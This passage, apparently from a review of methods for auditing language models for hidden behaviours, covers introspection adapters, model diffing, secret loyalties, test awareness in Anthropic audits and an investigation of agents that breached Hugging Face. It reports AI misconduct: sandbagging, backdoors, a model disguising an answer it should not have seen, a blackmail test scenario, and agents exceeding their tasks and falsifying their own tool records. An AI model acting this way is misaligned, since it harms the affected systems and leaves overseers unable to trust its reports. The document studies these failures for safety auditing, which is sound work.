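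The autoencoder helped agents connect the habits to the motive but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any setting. In earlier experiments they helped only when their training data included the Oxford documents, so they may have served mainly as a way to find the incriminating text.

Direct access to the training data was a strong alternative. Agents that could search only the pretraining data often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and adding the autoencoder did not help them further. Agents did worse when they could also search the data from later training, because they expected to find the cause there and spent most of their searches on it.

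### Training models to report their own behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used access to the weights to improve self-reports. They fine-tuned several hundred copies of one base model, giving each a different known behaviour. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, so that any copy would describe its own behaviour with it attached. An investigator can attach the same adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same base and ask the model what it has learned.

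With this tool, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The last two figures differ from AuditBench's current results, apparently because they come from the earlier release, so the 59% should not be ranked against the 58.0% for completion with a helper.

An open copy of the model with the hidden motive admitted 16 of the 52 biases with the adapter and 2 without it. Even with the adapter, it never said that it was trying to please a reward model. On this model, the adapter therefore revealed habits but not the motive, which the natural language autoencoder did reveal.

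The main weakness is false reports. When a model has no behaviour of the kind the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to produce descriptions from its training set. Shenoy and colleagues also tried it on two models that sandbag (underperform on purpose). Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses described some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models without this behaviour. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such response raises the probability that a given model does so from 10% to only about 19%.

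### Comparing a tuned model with its base

An investigator who has the model from before fine-tuning can look for what changed instead of searching the whole model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did this with nothing but the two models' logits. For a text $x$ and a token $v$, they compute

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{tuned}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{base}}(x)$$

where $\ell_v$ is the token's logit. Their recommended settings use the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary web texts. At each position they note the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, and then they count which tokens appear on these lists most often.

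The method can detect changes far too small to see in the model's writing. Suppose that after "The train leaves at", the base model gives "chocolate" a probability of one in a million, and fine-tuning raises its logit by 1.5. If the other logits hardly change, the new probability is about 4.5 in a million. An investigator would almost never see the word in sampled text, but it could still rank among the tokens whose logits rose most.

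On the open copy of the model with the hidden motive, the top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language) and many forms of "AI". Kocher and colleagues linked tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases, but they did this by matching the tokens to a list they already had. For example, they linked "math" to a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. An investigator without the list would have little chance of making that connection.

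In a separate experiment, Kocher and colleagues mixed unrelated data into the fine-tuning, which makes its purpose harder to detect. At every proportion of unrelated data they tried, their method, which uses token probabilities, found more relevant tokens than one that compares activations. An agent given these tokens also described the purpose of the fine-tuning more accurately. Token probabilities were more useful than activations here, at least with these two methods.

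Another comparison, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, used the AuditBench models themselves. It describes a white-box method that keeps only the dominant direction of the change in each weight matrix, and a black-box method that amplifies differences in the logits. It reports that the white-box method did much better than earlier methods on document-trained models, but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones. The black-box method performed as well as the white-box one. It can also work without the base model, by comparing the tuned model with itself under a safety prompt.

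Comparing two models' behaviour still depends on the texts used for the comparison. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with one that has a language model describe differences between two models' answers. Both methods missed a planted assumption about gender because it rarely showed on the 1,000 user prompts in the test. The differences they did find were real, but were side effects of the fine-tuning.

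Looking at the weights might avoid this problem. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) studies backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. It ranks vocabulary tokens by how strongly they align with directions that the model learned to respond to during fine-tuning, so a trigger could rank highly even if nobody had typed it.

### How easily a model learns a behaviour

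Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, measured a different response, which is how readily a model takes up a behaviour in further training. Their idea is that a model that already behaves badly in some hidden context needs less training to behave that way everywhere. They fine-tune it on obvious examples of the behaviour but let only a small share $p$ of the trainable weights change. They then divide the resulting score by the score after training all of them:

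$$R = \frac{e(M_{p})}{e(M_{1})}$$

Here $e$ measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. The share of weights matters because no model learns anything if it is too small, and every model learns something if it is too large.

Kane and colleagues first tested five controls and five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks, half of them prefills, elicited the behaviour at indistinguishable rates in both groups. Training 5% of the weights separated each misbehaving model from its control. The method also separated seven AuditBench-style models built on Qwen3-14B from the original, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adapter weights could change.

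The investigator needs to guess the behaviour roughly but does not need to guess the context that triggers it. The examples for the seven models were related to the planted behaviours but did not match them exactly. Kane and colleagues chose these seven models because they showed their behaviours clearly. The researchers did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

They also tested two behaviours that nobody had planted. Gemma3-27b-it tends to express apparent distress after several turns of conversation, while Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct do not. Training only 15% to 25% of the adapter weights on distressed answers made Gemma show about as much distress as full training did, but the other two models did not reach their own full-training levels. Gemma also needed a smaller share of the weights to learn distress than to learn two unrelated habits, answering in Greek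 and mentioning birds.

An earlier search over many prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. The same approach can therefore work outside artificial examples, although two such behaviours are weak evidence.

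### When investigators need a hint

Prompting fails to reveal some planted behaviours unless the investigator already knows part of what to look for. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained models to favour one person or organisation, the principal, in narrow circumstances. Neither fixed black-box techniques nor Petri detected the loyalty when the auditor did not know the principal's identity.

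Even when the auditor knew both the principal and the circumstances, the results were inconclusive. The smallest trained model showed loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations, but its untrained counterpart gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. Without this comparison, an auditor could easily have reported a loyalty that no one had planted.

*Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* describes a game in which one team trains two similar networks, only one of them on data with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team has to identify that network. On image networks, methods based on adversarial attacks (inputs altered to cause errors) picked the right network every time, with the help of hints. Few of the methods for image networks could be applied to language models. Successful audits of language models needed some hint about the undesired behaviour, but with that hint, both standard black-box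 and white-box methods could reveal it.

Neither exercise shows that white-box access solves the problem. The loyalty results show only that certain prompts failed, and auditors needed hints in the differential audits with both kinds of access. In both cases the auditors lacked a hypothesis to test, and Lindley's formula does not provide one.

### The dispute over access

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. Besides the problem of rare inputs, they note that the auditor's choice of prompts biases the results, and that a developer who knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the model separately from the filters around it. AuditBench, however, found black-box tools strongest.

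AuditBench does not contradict Casper and colleagues. Anyone who holds the weights can also run every black-box tool, so white-box access cannot reduce what an audit could achieve. AuditBench compares individual tools, and it shows only that five particular white-box tools were less useful to one agent than three particular ways of prompting.

The results suggest that auditors don't always find more when they are given more tools or data. The agent did 13 points worse with honesty steering, and extra training data made agents in the auditing game less successful. A team with little time may do better with one good tool than with complete access and no plan for using it.

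Methods with the same label can also have different requirements. The table uses Casper and colleagues' categories, including "outside-the-box" access, their term for information about how a system was developed and deployed.

| Method | What the investigator needs | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Prompts and replies | Black-box |
| Text completion, user sampling | Control over the raw text, without the chat format | Black-box, but beyond most public interfaces |
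| *Diff Mining* | Logits of the tuned model and its base | Grey-box |
| Limited fine-tuning | Training that changes only some of the weights | White-box |
| Natural language autoencoders | Activations, and training of two copies of the model | White-box |
| Introspection adapters | Weights, and many models with known behaviours | White-box |
| Search of the pretraining data | The data | Outside-the-box |

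An outside auditor with an ordinary chat interface is therefore closer to AuditBench's 35.5% than to its 58.0%. The best black-box results support giving outside auditors more access than they usually get, though not necessarily access to activations. The quick success of data searches supports Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access.

The ranking may also change with a better investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and much stronger ones are now available. A stronger agent might recognise what a list of features means, which would favour the white-box tools. It might also write better prompts without a helper, and nobody has shown which effect would be larger.

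The tools are also changing. AuditBench's sparse autoencoder and oracle tools needed several rounds of filtering before an agent could use them, and the introspection adapter came out only weeks after the first release. It is too early to conclude from AuditBench that activations are a poor channel, but it supports trying varied prompts outside the chat format before methods that need more resources.

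Artificial secrets are a harder problem because they can favour either side of the comparison. Training a model on documents about a behaviour makes that behaviour easier to extract by text completion. Narrow fine-tuning also leaves unusually clear traces in activations and weights, which helps white-box tools and comparisons with a base model. A fault that develops gradually throughout training might offer neither advantage, and there might be no earlier version without the fault for comparison.

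AuditBench also tests for lasting tendencies, so its results may not apply to passing states. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion all replace the original input. They can show that a model tends to behave differently in tests, but not whether it suspected a test when it read a particular prompt. To find that out, an investigator needs a signal from the original run, such as its activations, token probabilities or chain of thought. The § sign in Donnelly and colleagues' model is a better check on such signals than AuditBench.

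## Evidence from audits of released models and an incident investigation

When developers audit a model before release, they have no planted sign such as § to check their findings against. They can only check whether a second channel supports what they found in the first. That support is weak evidence if both channels could be wrong for the same reason.

### English prompts and Russian answers

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, partly with natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the model answered in Russian when a user mentioned vodka in an English prompt. The explanations of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, and references to Russian appeared even in explanations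 of activations before the word "vodka".

When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so that word was not the cause. They also searched for language names in the explanations of five transcripts, where the answers were in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The explanations consistently named the language of the answer well before the answer began, and almost never named other foreign languages. A verbaliser that invented languages at random would not produce this pattern.

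Because the idea persisted, the researchers suspected the training data. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such pairs. On these pairs, a model can predict the language of the response only by inferring the prompt's original language, so training would reward it for detecting faint clues to that language.

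The mismatched pairs in the training data are the strongest support for the explanation, because an error by the verbaliser could not have put them there. But they don't show whether the model learned to represent "the user is a Russian speaker" or "the answer will be in Russian". The pairs could teach a model either one, and both would lead a verbaliser to mention Russian early. Retraining without the pairs would test whether they caused the behaviour.

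In another case, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving 48 as an answer although its own calculations gave 24. Before reading any activations, the researchers already suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers. With the Russian replies, their hypothesis came from the explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that they would otherwise have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle.

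### A tool result that the model ignored

The audit also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. In one test, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code tool. The testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its system prompt told it to report results accurately.

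The explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, then relied on that stored answer. They mentioned deception and error only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

They checked this with an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to a particular output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. Both the early answer and the tool's result influenced the final answer, but the early answer influenced it more.

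The graph supports the account of where 491 came from but doesn't test the claim about intent. That claim depends on what the explanations left out at earlier tokens, and an autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well while omitting something important.

### How often Opus 4.6 recognised a test

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer is going to replace it and that the engineer is having an affair. It could use the affair for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning never mentioned a test. But one explanation of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

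To find out how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. A language model then judged whether each explanation showed awareness of a test, and they flagged a transcript if at least one did. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them, but this checks only the grading, not whether the explanations are true.

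According to Anthropic, this method found signs of test awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. In the destructive-action test, the model's text never mentioned a test. The rate in real conversations on claude.ai was below 1%. In ten of 16 evaluations, the rate measured from activations was above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned a test.

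Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use 4% as an approximate noise floor because the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%, so a score slightly above 5% could be noise. The flagging rule also magnifies small errors. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts.

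The grader counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as test awareness, so much of the 26% may be cases where the model recognised a well-known benchmark. Donnelly and colleagues' results suggest that this is different from suspecting that someone was checking its conduct.

### Why agreement with expectation is weaker than ground truth

Nobody can observe the suspicion itself, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should raise or lower it and checked whether the readings moved as expected. One such test compared readings from evaluations with readings from real traffic.

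They also had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about an unknown compound became a message from a chemist who had just made the compound and wanted to know which of four possibilities it was. The rate of test awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

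They also steered the model with a vector derived from prompts that say it is being tested. On all six evaluations in this experiment, steering towards test awareness raised the rate and steering away from it lowered the rate.

We would expect these results if the explanations tracked the model's suspicion, but they have other possible causes. A verbaliser that merely reacted to test-like wording would also respond less often to the rewritten prompts. In the steering experiment, the researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the verbaliser may simply have described the vector.

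Researchers also can't infer the true rate from a change in the expected direction. Suppose the model suspected a test on 20% of the original prompts and 10% of the rewritten ones. Readings of 80% and 40% would show the expected drop, and so would readings of 2% and 1%. With a planted behaviour, researchers could count the misses and false alarms and find out which pair was closer to the true rates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

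The blackmail test offers a partial check because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The activation measure gave a lower rate of suspicion than the text did. Sampling probably explains some of the gap, since 50 random tokens will miss a 20-token remark in a 4,000-token response 78% of the time. But the researchers also examined tokens next to the remarks, and the explanations for those tokens did not mention a test either. An explanation that doesn't mention a test is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't suspect one.

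### Disagreements between channels in later system cards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the published report of the model's test results, compares two ways of reading test awareness from activations during automated audits. One applies a verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns, and the other uses a probe built from pairs of prompts that describe the same situation with and without saying that it is a test. Before the comparison, Anthropic removed audits whose instructions mentioned evaluation or monitoring.

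Using the verbaliser and the model's text, Anthropic found test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, and the model usually did not mention it. Another 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. The rate is much higher when counted by conversation, as 28.7% of conversations contained some unmentioned awareness. In about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions, the figure was 0.3%.

The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's. The card describes four conversations that both methods flagged, including one in which the model refuses to help buy enriched uranium and discusses nuclear proliferation as if the request were real. Anthropic is more confident about these cases because the methods agree. However, two unrelated methods that flag 5% and 7.6% of turns will both flag about four turns in every thousand by chance. A few shared examples therefore add little support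 unless the overlap is greater than that.

Anthropic also tested whether representations of this kind affect behaviour, which the probe and the verbaliser do not show. It suppressed directions related to testing and monitoring in an earlier version of the model. That version became modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and assist with misuse, but its tendencies towards deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

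Behaviour can be ambiguous too. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials that it should not have used. Steering away from a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made this search less common because the model no longer considered it. Moderate steering towards the feature also made the search less common, but because the model recognised the danger and refused the task. An auditor who recorded only the number of searches could not have told these two causes apart.

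In another case, an earlier version of the model was told not to read certain database records. An overly broad query returned one of them, and it contained the answer to the model's task. The model submitted that answer and, in its written reasoning, explained how to make the result look less suspicious. Features related to cheating became active only after the answer appeared, which suggests that the query was an accident. The verbaliser's output was similar, but both methods use activations from the same passage, and those activations also reflect what the model was writing. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the mismatched training pairs in the Russian case.

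Training data were also more useful than activations when Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of misconduct had become more common during training. Anthropic had difficulty tracing these changes to particular internal representations, but in some cases a simple text search found training examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

Later cards give more reason to doubt written remarks as a measure of test awareness. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. It describes significant rates of both test awareness and reasoning about being graded in Mythos 5, and notes that the model does not always put either into words. If the share of suspicions that a model mentions changes between versions, a rise in written remarks doesn't show that the model suspects tests more often. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security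 Institute's monitor missed more violations when it saw the chain of thought as well as the actions, so those two signals conflicted.

### The evidence after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outside investigators could and could not examine. The investigators were two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one researcher from Redwood Research, and they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

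| Source of evidence | What the investigators had | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with raw chains of thought | About 1,300 | Many lack small parts, and about 7% contain false records |
| Messages and files the agents exchanged | More than 70,000 | The agents also communicated elsewhere |
| OpenAI's researchers | Conversations with nine of them | OpenAI's own investigation was still under way |
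| The main model | No access | OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it |
| The origin of the behaviour in training | Nothing | Outside the agreed scope |

An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents. The investigators could not use this model, and OpenAI said that its own researchers could not either. The investigators had a great deal of text that the agents had produced, but no access to the model, so they could not rerun an agent with one message removed, ask it a question, or read its activations.

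The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could find. OpenAI first provided about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and these contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. It later supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check that this set was nearly complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random. They found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely author for six more. They learned only at this stage that some agents had altered their own records.

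At least 96 transcripts contain false records of tool calls. All the cases METR found were small, easily recognised tests. METR looked for subtler changes and found none, but it cannot rule them out, and its automated search missed some alterations it knew about from other evidence. METR also found no sign that agents had tried to manipulate their chains of thought, but that search could only have found plans that the agents wrote about in their reasoning.

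OpenAI's own report states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found false outputs in the transcripts it received. Both statements can be true only if they refer to different logs.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% or so of the agents. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR saw no specific case of lying but isn't confident it would have detected one.

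The agents often wrote that their assigned tasks were impossible, and OpenAI had evidence for this beyond the agents' own accounts. In its evaluations, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that came up on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This supports the agents' explanation that they went beyond their instructions because their tasks were impossible.

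OpenAI also says that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running. This is plausible given how openly the agents wrote about their plans. But detecting a known incident doesn't show how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind of misconduct, or how many false alarms it would raise.

### What planted behaviours and field evidence can each show

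Field evidence can reveal problems that nobody would have thought to plant. For example, researchers who compare auditing methods usually assume that their transcripts are accurate, but the July incident showed that they may not be. Field evidence can also change estimates of risk. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. A planted behaviour could not justify such a change, because it doesn't show how often similar behaviour arises when nobody intends it.

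Field evidence doesn't show how many faults a method misses. Suppose auditors follow up twenty suspicious readings and confirm three faults. The method found every fault if the model has only three, but missed nine tenths of them if it has thirty, and the auditors would see the same result either way. They could distinguish these possibilities with AuditBench, but not with the published cases from Opus 4.6, which are examples rather than a complete count of successes and failures.

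Developers can turn a real-world case into a controlled test once they know what to look for. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. Adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products reduced the rate, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more. Transcripts of the incident alone could not have shown this, because the agents had run without those safeguards.
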